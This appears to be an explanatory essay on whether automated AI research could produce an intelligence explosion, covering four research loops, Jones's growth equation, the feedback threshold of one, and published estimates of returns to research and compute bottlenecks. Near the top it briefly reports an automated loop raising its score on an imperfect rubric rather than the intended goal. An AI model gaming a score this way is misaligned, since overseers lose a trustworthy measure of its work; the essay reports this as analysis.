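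The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. That is perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people had, so the comparison is better evidence of what plentiful, cheap labour can do than of skill per hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The loop became very good at raising its score, but the score was an imperfect measure of what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

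The fourth loop produces research papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu et al., *Nature*, March 2026) describes a pipeline that generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments and drafts the manuscript. People picked three of its papers and, with the organisers' permission, the team submitted them to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, though workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference. Of the loops, this one came nearest to covering the whole research process, but its result is the hardest to express as a gain, because a paper can satisfy reviewers without making any AI system better.

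| Loop | What it could change | Who chose the goal and the score | Gain | Did the improved system do the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | Google's engineers; running time | 1% less training time for Gemini | Yes, but months later and through human engineers |
| Autoresearch | One training file | Karpathy; prediction of unseen text | 11% less time to match GPT-2 | No |
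| Weak-to-strong researcher | The method of supervision | Anthropic's researchers; share of the gap recovered | 97%, against 23% for two people | No |
| Paper pipeline | Ideas, experiments and text | Lu and colleagues; human reviewers | One of three papers good enough for a workshop | No |

The gains are clearest where a machine can compute a score that is hard to game. A timer or a proof checker is best. A fixed set of test questions is weaker, since a system can learn the quirks of those questions. A model's rating of its own work is weakest, because any error in the rating goes straight into the next version. This suggests that AI could take over much of the direction-setting wherever someone can build a reliable check on whether a direction worked. That leaves the decision about what is worth checking, which people made in all four cases.

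### Closed but slowing, open but speeding up

A loop that passes the removal test can still slow down, like Good's series with the shrinking steps. If a loop takes 12 months to double its algorithmic efficiency, the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 2.5 times as much research work as the last, the next two will take 15 months and almost 19 months. If each needs only 1.6 times as much, they will take 9.6 and 7.7 months. Both loops are equally closed, but the first slows down because the work gets harder faster than the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues accordingly conclude that AI progress would fade even after full automation if diminishing returns were strong enough.

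Closing a loop too early would slow progress. The invented company at adequacy would go from 120 improvements a year to two if it ran the loop without its staff. So even if someone could determine the date of adequacy, we would learn little from it about when progress speeds up.

Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion could start well before AI research is fully automated, because AI that only helps people can already provide a large boost, and in some economic models the feedback becomes strong enough to start one while people still do part of the work.

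Anthropic may be an example of a large speedup with people still in the loop. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, METR judged in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that its internal AI systems were likely contributing. A doubled rate is not yet self-sustaining acceleration, since extra compute could account for part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't easily work out how large that part is.

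## Calculate whether the feedback exceeds one

A research loop speeds up when the strength of its feedback is above one. Taking people out of the loop doesn't show whether it has passed that threshold. People who discuss this number often borrow words such as "critical" and "self-sustaining" from nuclear physics, where a different number also has a threshold at one. The two numbers are easy to confuse, but they have different meanings both above and below one.

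### Fermi's pile

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) used the first human-made critical nuclear reaction to introduce the question of how much AI systems would gain by reinvesting their improvements in further improvement. Enrico Fermi's team started that reaction on 2 December 1942 at the University of Chicago, in a large pile of uranium and graphite bricks. A uranium atom that splits gives off neutrons, which can split more atoms.

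Whether a reactor's chain reaction sustains itself depends on the neutron multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. While *k* was below one, the neutron level rose a little each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod further out, then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said, "Now it will become self-sustaining." With *k* at 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

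That makes 14 doublings, or an increase of about 16,000-fold, and the last doubling took as long as the first. Each neutron acts independently of the others, so a pile with 1 percent more neutrons also gains neutrons 1 percent faster. The pile's feedback, measured as an elasticity like a research loop's, is therefore exactly one. The feedback in a nuclear bomb, where *k* may be around 2.3, is also exactly one. The neutrons multiply far faster there, but their percentage growth rate still doesn't depend on how many there already are.

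| | Below one | Exactly one | Above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron factor *k* | The reaction dies out, or levels off if an outside source keeps adding neutrons | Constant level | Exponential growth |
| Research feedback (an elasticity) | Growth with ever longer doublings | Exponential growth | Growth with ever shorter doublings |

Yudkowsky said in a footnote that he wasn't arguing by analogy, but he kept the reactor's convention. He describes an exponentially growing world economy as having a *k* slightly above one, while an economist would say its feedback is exactly one. For the pile to behave like a research loop with feedback above one, *k* would have to rise with the number of neutrons. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a later retelling, describes a hypothetical case in which some unknown effect raises *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the number of neutrons grows 16,000-fold, before anyone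 can react.

The comparison does hold in one respect, since the factor alone doesn't determine the speed of growth in either the pile or a research loop. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons in the pile came out with a delay, and without them *k* was only 0.9946. The reaction couldn't grow without waiting for them, so it took two minutes to double. If *k* had been 1.0006 even without the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

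Fermi understood neutrons and uranium atoms well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could be so precise about AI. The condition for a research loop to accelerate is easy to derive, but the assumptions behind it are much less certain than Fermi's.

### An equation for discovery

The derivation starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced. Many earlier models of growth predicted that an economy with more researchers would have a higher growth *rate*. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction, and modified the model to fit. With *E* for research labour, the central equation is:

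dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed of discovery, the amount by which algorithmic efficiency *A* rises per month. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher, and the caret means "to the power of". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains the exponent λ as a "stepping-on-toes" effect and β as a "fishing-out" effect.

Suppose a company doubles its research staff overnight. If λ is 1, the company makes discoveries twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, it makes them only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some of the new people repeat work others are already doing. Economists normally take λ to be at most 1.

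Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate on the left and δ × E^λ / A^β on the right. If the staff stays the same, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β, so the rate halves when β is 1. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and a fixed staff could sustain exponential progress forever.

When β is above zero, a fixed staff makes slower and slower progress, so steady progress requires a growing staff. Jones thought modern economies had kept growing this way. New ideas get harder to find, but earlier ideas allowed the population to grow exponentially, which provided more people to look for new ones. An AI research loop could work the same way, with copies of a model in place of people.

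According to Ord, equations by the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff (1985) and Hans Moravec (around 2000) let AI labour speed up the improvement of computer chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used the economists' version of the equation to ask what would happen if only the software improved and the chips stayed the same. They defend the equation partly because it can explain a common pattern, in which a technology improves exponentially while the number of people working on it also grows exponentially. Image recognition and language models have both followed this pattern. But they call most of this evidence speculative or indirect, and accept that some other relationship might describe AI research better.

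### Letting the software do the research

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the company's stock of chips never changes. If *A* doubles because each AI researcher now needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then proportional to *A*, so E = sA, where *s* depends on how many chips the company has. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

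dA/dt = δ × (sA)^λ × A^(1−β) = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Here *c* combines the constants δ and s^λ. Dividing by *A* again gives the growth rate:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as *A* rises, whereas a smaller λ makes the growth rate fall. So progress accelerates only if the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are above one.

Each doubling of *A* doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The loop accelerates if the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas.

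The number of chips affects only *c*. A company with ten times the chips would start out faster, but its test result would be the same because λ and β would not change. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. That many researchers would make research much faster from the first day, but their number would not determine whether each doubling takes less time than the one before.

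Eth and Davidson separate these two questions. They expect full automation to cut the doubling time of AI efficiency from about six months to perhaps one or two months, simply because there would be so many more researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the last, as in the two closed loops compared earlier. In their illustration, the first doubling takes two months. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the next two last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes 1.5 times as much, the next two last 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress would stay exponential if the work exactly doubled each time.

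*r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is about 0.63 in the fizzling example and about 1.7 in the accelerating one. This definition agrees with the ratio λ/β. If *A* grows at a steady rate, E^λ/A^β must stay constant, so *A* has to double λ/β times whenever research effort doubles. The definition also lets us estimate *r* while the research is still under way.

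Yudkowsky's paper gives an example of strong acceleration that he calls deliberately naive. If human researchers double the speed of chips every 18 months, researchers who run on those chips should need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the next and 4.5 for the one after that. In Jones's terms, this sets λ to 1 and β to 0, which assumes that a research staff of constant size produced all of the past improvement and that ideas never became harder to find. But Yudkowsky also mentions that the chip maker Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into each generation of chips. If chips needed that extra effort to keep improving, β is above zero and the doubling time falls more slowly. Yudkowsky didn't believe the numbers himself, only that research should go substantially faster once researchers can speed up their own thinking.

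### Same tipping point, different sizes

Published work on this question uses at least two different numbers. Eth and Davidson, and Chan and colleagues, report the ratio λ/β and call it *r*. Cunningham and colleagues use the total feedback elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of discovery rises when *A* rises by 1 percent. Ord uses the same number as Cunningham and colleagues, expressed as the exponent on *A* in the equation for the speed of discovery, but also calls it *r*.

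The exponent and the total feedback elasticity are the same quantity, 1+λ−β. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the total by adding up the two paths through which *A* affects discovery. Existing knowledge directly affects how hard the next idea is to find, which contributes 1−β. The path through the AI workforce contributes λ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the total is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, and the ratio λ/β is 2.0.

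All of these measures cross one at the same moment, because λ/β is above one exactly when λ−β is above zero. Away from one, their values can differ widely. Someone who put "r = 2.0" from one paper into Ord's equation would conclude that each doubling takes half as long as the last, when for these values it takes 81 percent as long. If the first doubling takes a year, progress becomes ten times as fast after almost five years, but the mistaken reader would expect that in under two.

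| λ | β | Returns to research, λ/β | Total feedback elasticity, 1+λ−β | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 93% |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 115% |

Only the values 1.40 and 1.01 in the table come from data. They produce the fastest acceleration, even though their ratio is lower than 2.0. The ratio determines whether a loop accelerates, while the difference λ−β determines how quickly its doublings shorten. The ratio and the elasticity are equal when β is 1, so an author whose estimate of β is close to 1 could confuse them without noticing.

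### A tenfold pace in 17 months

To illustrate how progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which they got by averaging Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. For the first doubling they used 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency.

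The doublings then take about 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and so on. After about 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. Over those 17 months *A* would rise about 370-fold, compared with 14-fold if every doubling took 4.5 months.

A λ of 1.40 is questionable because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast, as if people helped each other more than they got in each other's way. If we lowered λ to 1 and left β alone, *r* would be 0.99 and there would be no acceleration. But changing λ alone is probably too harsh, because when research effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, we can mostly estimate only the ratio of λ to β, with little information about either one separately. If we lower both in proportion, to 1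 and 0.72, each doubling takes 82 percent as long as the last and the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months. The exact date therefore depends on the individual values of λ and β, which are hard to measure, but progress still accelerates if their ratio stays the same.

The starting point of 4.5 months is also open to question, because it comes from a period when people did most of the research and their supply of compute was growing fast. A fully automated company would have far more researchers, and if its first doubling took one month, as Eth and Davidson assume for illustration, it would reach the tenfold pace in less than four months. But with fixed compute, the first doubling could take longer than a doubling does now. Chan and colleagues' calculation also leaves out bottlenecks from compute and data, and it requires *r* to stay roughly constant and above one through more than eight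 doublings.

They also acknowledge that economists have tested models of this kind on technologies and economies that grow by a few percent a year, and that nobody knows whether the same equation holds when efficiency doubles in months. The calculation shows how quickly a loop with these returns could speed up, but it doesn't forecast when anything will happen.

### Progress that slows without stopping

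If λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, the ratio is 0.8, so the loop fails the test. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, the next two take 5.2 and 5.9 months, each about 15 percent longer than the last. After 17 months, *A* has risen about 9-fold, compared with 14-fold if every doubling took 4.5 months.

Solving the equation shows that *A* grows as the fifth power of time. After *t* months, it is very nearly (1 + t/30)^5 times its original value. That makes it 32 times as high after two and a half years, 243 times after five years, and over 3,000 times after ten. By then a doubling takes almost two years, much longer than at the start, but in this model growth never stops.

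If the elasticity *p* is below one, *A* grows as time to the power 1/(1−*p*). An elasticity of 0.8 gives the fifth power, and 0.5 gives the square. At zero, *A* grows linearly, and below zero it grows more slowly than that. Yudkowsky uses the word "fizzle" for feedback below one, as do Eth and Davidson, so the term covers all of these cases.

A fizzle can still produce rapid progress if its first doublings are quick. With *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. (They set λ to 1 here, which makes each doubling 35 percent longer than the last.) In a more extreme case they consider, *r* is 0.9 and the first doubling takes only three days. That loop would go through 30 doublings in its first year, which is roughly five years of progress at the 2025 rate, and would make about a year and a half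 of progress at that rate in its second. It is a fizzle by the test because every doubling takes longer than the one before, even though anyone who lived through the first year would call it an explosion. Feedback below one therefore does little by itself to rule out AI improving faster than institutions can adapt.

At exactly one, *A* grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. Cunningham and colleagues call this a knife-edge, since any small change in λ or β would push the feedback above or below one. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep it at one by adding barriers when progress feels too fast and removing them when it feels too slow. Countries imposed and lifted restrictions like this during the COVID pandemic, and the number of people each patient infected stayed near one for long periods. Barriers could also hold the pace of AI progress steady, but they wouldn't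 change the underlying returns to research, so the acceleration could resume once they were removed.

Progress changes only slightly as the feedback crosses one. With a total feedback elasticity of 0.99, the doubling time grows by 7 percent over ten doublings, and with 1.01 it shrinks by 7 percent. Measurements of AI progress are noisy enough that the two cases would look the same for years. The crossing is easier to see in a reactor, where the recorded trace levels off below one and keeps climbing above it, whereas progress in a research loop keeps climbing even when the feedback is just below one.

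### How many researchers is a better model worth?

The derivation depends on E = sA, the assumption that better AI is equivalent to proportionally more researchers. If efficiency means how little compute a finished model needs to run, the assumption follows almost directly, because a model that needs half the compute can run in twice as many copies. But most measurements of *A* concern how little compute a company needs to *train* a model of a given ability. A company that becomes twice as efficient at training will usually build a better model with the same chips, and it isn't obvious how many extra researchers that improvement is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, and call the assumption "potentially questionable".

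How much the assumption matters depends on the other numbers. In their example, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, progress accelerates only if a doubling of training efficiency is worth at least 65 percent more researchers. The acceleration is stronger if the doubling is worth more than twice as many researchers. For example, if each 1 percent gain in efficiency were worth 1.2 percent more researchers, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 11 months instead of 17.

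Cunningham and colleagues account for this by splitting the link into two elasticities, the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capabilities and the effect of capabilities on total research effort. Their condition is that *r* multiplied by both elasticities exceeds one. When AI does all the research and better AI counts as proportionally more researchers, the two elasticities multiply to one and the condition reduces to r > 1. While people and machines share the work, the product of the elasticities may be much smaller, and *r* would have to be correspondingly larger.

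There are good reasons to think a better model is worth more than extra copies. Yudkowsky argues that improving minds matters more than adding them, since no number of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of one human. Chan and colleagues likewise doubt that any number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius. Ord points out that a mathematical model in which *A* measures only efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter and would presumably do so when that was more productive.

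However, a training gain might produce abilities that are of little use in research, or the improved models might all have the same blind spots, so that ten thousand of them would find little more than a hundred could. Nobody has measured how better models compare with more researchers well enough to rule out either possibility.

Eth and Davidson avoid the difficulty by counting a capability improvement as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as twice the number of copies would. Better AI is then equivalent to proportionally more researchers by definition. But the definition also changes what *r* has to measure, and the existing estimates for AI research use training efficiency, which may have different returns. Eth and Davidson have one piece of evidence that the two are similar. When OpenAI tracked image-recognition systems during the 2010s, running efficiency doubled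 about every 15 months and training efficiency about every 16.

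## Estimate the returns to research from data

On a steady growth path, *A* doubles λ/β times whenever research effort doubles, so we can estimate *r* by dividing one growth rate by the other:

r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates this fraction as 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. The numerator is the growth in AI efficiency, and the denominator is the growth in the research staff of the leading companies. Both are in log points a year, a unit for continuous growth. Growth of 0.92 log points multiplies efficiency by e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year, and growth of 0.86 multiplies the staff by about 2.4. With a ratio of 1.07, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep the pace constant.

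That is a thin margin. If efficiency grew just 7 percent more slowly than Tadepalli assumes, *r* would fall below one. The uncertainty is much larger than that, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and *r* exceeds one in 56 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. (The paper adds a separate condition on how quickly AI takes over new research tasks.)

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models that anyone can download. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the cost of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, or 1.17 log points. The other half is split equally among three measurements of training efficiency: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and only 0.09 for an estimate that excludes scale-dependent gains. The top and bottom of the fraction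 describe different periods, because the 0.86 averages two estimates of staff growth since late 2022, while the cost data run only from April 2024 to November 2025.

### How the fraction failed in chess

The fraction equals *r* only if growth has settled into a steady path. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows how far apart the two can be, using data from 2013 to 2024 on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. The paper converts Stockfish's playing strength into efficiency, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling, and measures research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.4, which would mean strong acceleration. But fitting Jones's equation to the full record, with 255 measurements of strength, gives an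 *r* of 0.83. At that value such a loop would probably slow down, though the standard error of 0.15 implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.53 to 1.12.

The fraction can mislead. Suppose the same ten people work on a program for a decade, and it improves more slowly each year. Because the staff doesn't grow, the fraction divides by zero and gives infinite returns, even if the true returns are far below one. Another problem is that an average growth rate spreads sudden improvements over the whole period. Stockfish made such a jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

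No AI field had such a detailed record. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two older kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate each, which they compared with the number of people publishing in the field. They started from a distribution that allowed almost any value of *r*, from about 0.03 to 37, and used the one observation to narrow it. The central estimates were 1.44 for vision and 1.58 for reinforcement learning. The simple fraction gives 1.45 for vision, but that agreement is not very reassuring, because nobody could detect an error like the one in chess from a single growth rate.

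The method also assumes that research effort drives progress, but the data barely support this in its best-known application, the productivity of the American economy. Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The two had risen together so closely that 67 years of data held about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. The chess data did show an effect of testing on progress, but the developers may have tested more when they had promising ideas, which would confuse cause and effect.

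### Newer estimates for AI

Most of the estimates since 2025 are also above one, with wide ranges. Tadepalli lists a range of 1 to 4 from Eth and Davidson, who compared doubling times in several fields with the growth of research inputs. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 estimate from computer vision is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort in three subfields of AI by the number of published papers. They estimated returns to research of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. For language models, even the lower end of the 90 percent interval is slightly above one.

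They also estimated research effort inside one company, OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on compute grew by about 1.3 log points a year and its staff by 0.85. Ho and Whitfill weighted compute at about two thirds, its estimated share of OpenAI's research spending, on the theory that in a competitive market an input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes. Research effort then grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 log points a year. Training efficiency grew by about 1.1, so *r* is about 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96. Counting compute as a research input lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to just below one, although the two calculations also differ in other ways.

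| Source | Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of *r* | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Same | Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Same | Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Same | Logic solvers (SAT) | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Same | Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
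| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several software fields | Various | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | Not listed | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Same | Reinforcement learning | Papers | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
| Same | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Same | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | About 0.96 | None given |
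| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mostly language models | Staff of AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

The 2024 rows are mainly of historical interest, since they describe software that people wrote with little help from AI. The rows also aren't independent. Computer vision appears three times and contributes to Tadepalli's average, so a mistake in that field's record of progress could affect a third of the table.

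### Who counts as a researcher

The denominator, the growth of research effort, depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. With efficiency growth fixed at Tadepalli's 0.92, counting the staff of the leading AI companies gives an *r* of 1.07. Adding the compute they use for experiments raises the growth of research effort to 1.15 and lowers *r* to 0.80. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 percent a year, so counting them instead raises *r* to about 4.4.

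It isn't obvious which researchers to count, because ideas move between fields and between academia and companies. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a neural network. Language models depend on them, but the idea owes a lot to work on computer vision, so a count of language papers misses the people behind it. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise *r*. But many academic ideas may not work at the scale of the largest models, in which case the narrower count is more accurate.

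A count that misses half the researchers does not bias the estimate if the missing half grows at the same rate. The risk of bias is greatest in a young field, where the number of specialists grows quickly from almost nothing while the wider community they draw on grows slowly. Counting only the specialists then makes the returns look too low.

### Progress that came with more compute

Compute grew very fast throughout the period the AI estimates cover, so researchers could pick the easy ideas at each new scale. Those ideas would run out if the scale stayed the same. Davidson pointed this out in an online comment about image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI, which tracked the compute needed for one fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. If the number of authors grew at the same rate in both cases, the slower figure would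 cut the simple estimate for vision from 1.45 to about 0.82.

The strongest evidence on this point comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025). According to Tadepalli's summary, Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. The innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. The 0.09 in Tadepalli's average comes from this remaining factor. Using 0.09 alone instead of the average would put *r* at about 0.1.

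That would be too pessimistic for a loop with fixed compute. Researchers limited to the computers of 2012 would have gained little from the transformer, but a company that stopped buying chips today would still have an enormous stock of them. A new idea that helps only at large scale would help there immediately. The company would lose the extra benefit that its existing ideas bring each time the next training run is larger. Gundlach and colleagues' result shows that this benefit could have been a large part of past progress, but it doesn't establish how quickly researchers with a large, constant stock of chips would find new ideas.

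### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

Most of the estimates use training efficiency in place of inference efficiency, but Tadepalli's average gives more weight to inference. The two have improved at similar rates, 1.17 log points a year for inference and 0.99 for language model training, which suggests that the substitution introduces little error.

But the inference figure comes from a small number of models, and its 90 percent interval runs from a 1.5-fold to a 6.8-fold improvement a year. Some of the improvement may also have come from extra training compute. A company can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it to imitate a large one, so that it needs less compute to run at a given level of ability. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can reduce inference compute roughly tenfold. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't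 keep increasing its training compute this way.

Other omissions make the estimates too low. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, including better ways for models to use tools. These improvements have been important for AI agents, and including them would show faster software progress for the same research effort.

### The compute objection

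Even if *r* really is above one, a shortage of chips could stop the acceleration. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and if the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most may have to wait to use them. The effect depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above one, researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing and choosing their experiments more carefully, but if it is below one, compute becomes a bottleneck.

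Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They replaced research labour in Jones's equation with a combination of compute *K* and labour *L*:

research effort = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The constant γ sets the relative importance of compute. A company that minimises its costs uses more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper, and the size of that response gives σ. In this first version, σ came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that research labour can easily replace compute. When wages rose by 10 percent relative to the price of compute, the companies used about 28 percent more compute per employee.

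The second version assumes that researchers learn from experiments close in size to the largest training runs. It therefore replaces *K* with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its main training run. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

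The two versions conflict because they use different prices for compute. In both, the companies shifted their spending from people towards compute. One version uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. When buyers spend a larger share on something that has become cheaper, they are usually substituting it for something else. The other version uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew so quickly. Spending a larger share on something despite its rising price usually means that buyers can't do without it.

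Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both use only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and many of the wages are educated guesses. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially damaging to the second version, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. The first version has better data, but controlling for the size of the main training run completely changed its estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

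### If σ is below one

The value of σ affects the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI labour, which is the percentage by which effort rises when AI labour rises by 1 percent and compute stays fixed. The loop accelerates only if *r* multiplied by this elasticity is above one. If σ is above one, the elasticity approaches one as AI researchers multiply, and the test goes back to *r* > 1. If σ is exactly one, the elasticity is constant, and Ho and Whitfill estimate it at about a third because compute accounts for the other two thirds of research spending. Multiplying by a third brings all of their estimates of *r* below one, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.89 to 0.63. Tadepalli's estimate, from a model that leaves out experiment compute, would fall from 1.07 to about 0.36.

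If σ is below one, the elasticity falls towards zero, and the acceleration can't last at any value of *r* as long as new ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu point out that it could last only if ideas got *easier* to find as technology advanced. In that case a fixed human staff could set off an explosion without any AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

The bottleneck might still allow a large speedup. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example with ρ at −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold. When ρ is below zero, the labour term in the formula shrinks toward zero as *L* grows, so research effort can't exceed γ^(1/ρ) times its starting value. If compute and labour start with equal weights, the limit in this example is 0.5^(−5), or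 32. The limit falls to about 8 if compute has a weight of two thirds, and to 2 if the weights are equal but σ is 0.5.

A loop that jumped to such a pace would still fizzle, because its doublings would eventually get longer.

### Small runs and cheaper experiments

One reply to the objection is that researchers don't need experiments close to the largest scale. If they can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of that size, they can do a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that AI researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. Evidence from the loops described earlier is mixed. Karpathy's changes carried over to a larger model, but Anthropic's supervision method didn't transfer cleanly.

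The ability to extrapolate from small runs doesn't by itself remove the bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a constant ability to do this changes neither the estimate of σ nor the condition for an explosion. If AI researchers became ten times better at extrapolating, research effort would still have a limit, though one ten times higher. For the acceleration to continue, they would have to keep getting better at it as their numbers grew. That may be possible for a while, since finding better ways to extrapolate is itself a research problem.

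The other reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose an experiment consists of training a model to a fixed level of ability. When training efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. If the number of AI researchers also doubles, both inputs have doubled, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition is again r > 1.

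This works if the aim is to train a model of a given ability with fewer chips, but perhaps not if the aim is to build the best model that the company's chips can train. In the second case, a better algorithm improves the experiments and the main training run equally. An experiment that needed a tenth of the chips used in the main run still needs a tenth of them, so the company can't run more experiments than before. The second reply is therefore stronger for an explosion in the number of AI researchers than for one in their ability.

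### Data that would narrow the range

In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for learning all the other inputs together. AI companies could measure that rate fairly directly by keeping a fixed set of research tasks and recording how much inference compute each new model needs to complete them. They could also record each model's training compute, which would show how much of the saving came from longer training rather than better software.

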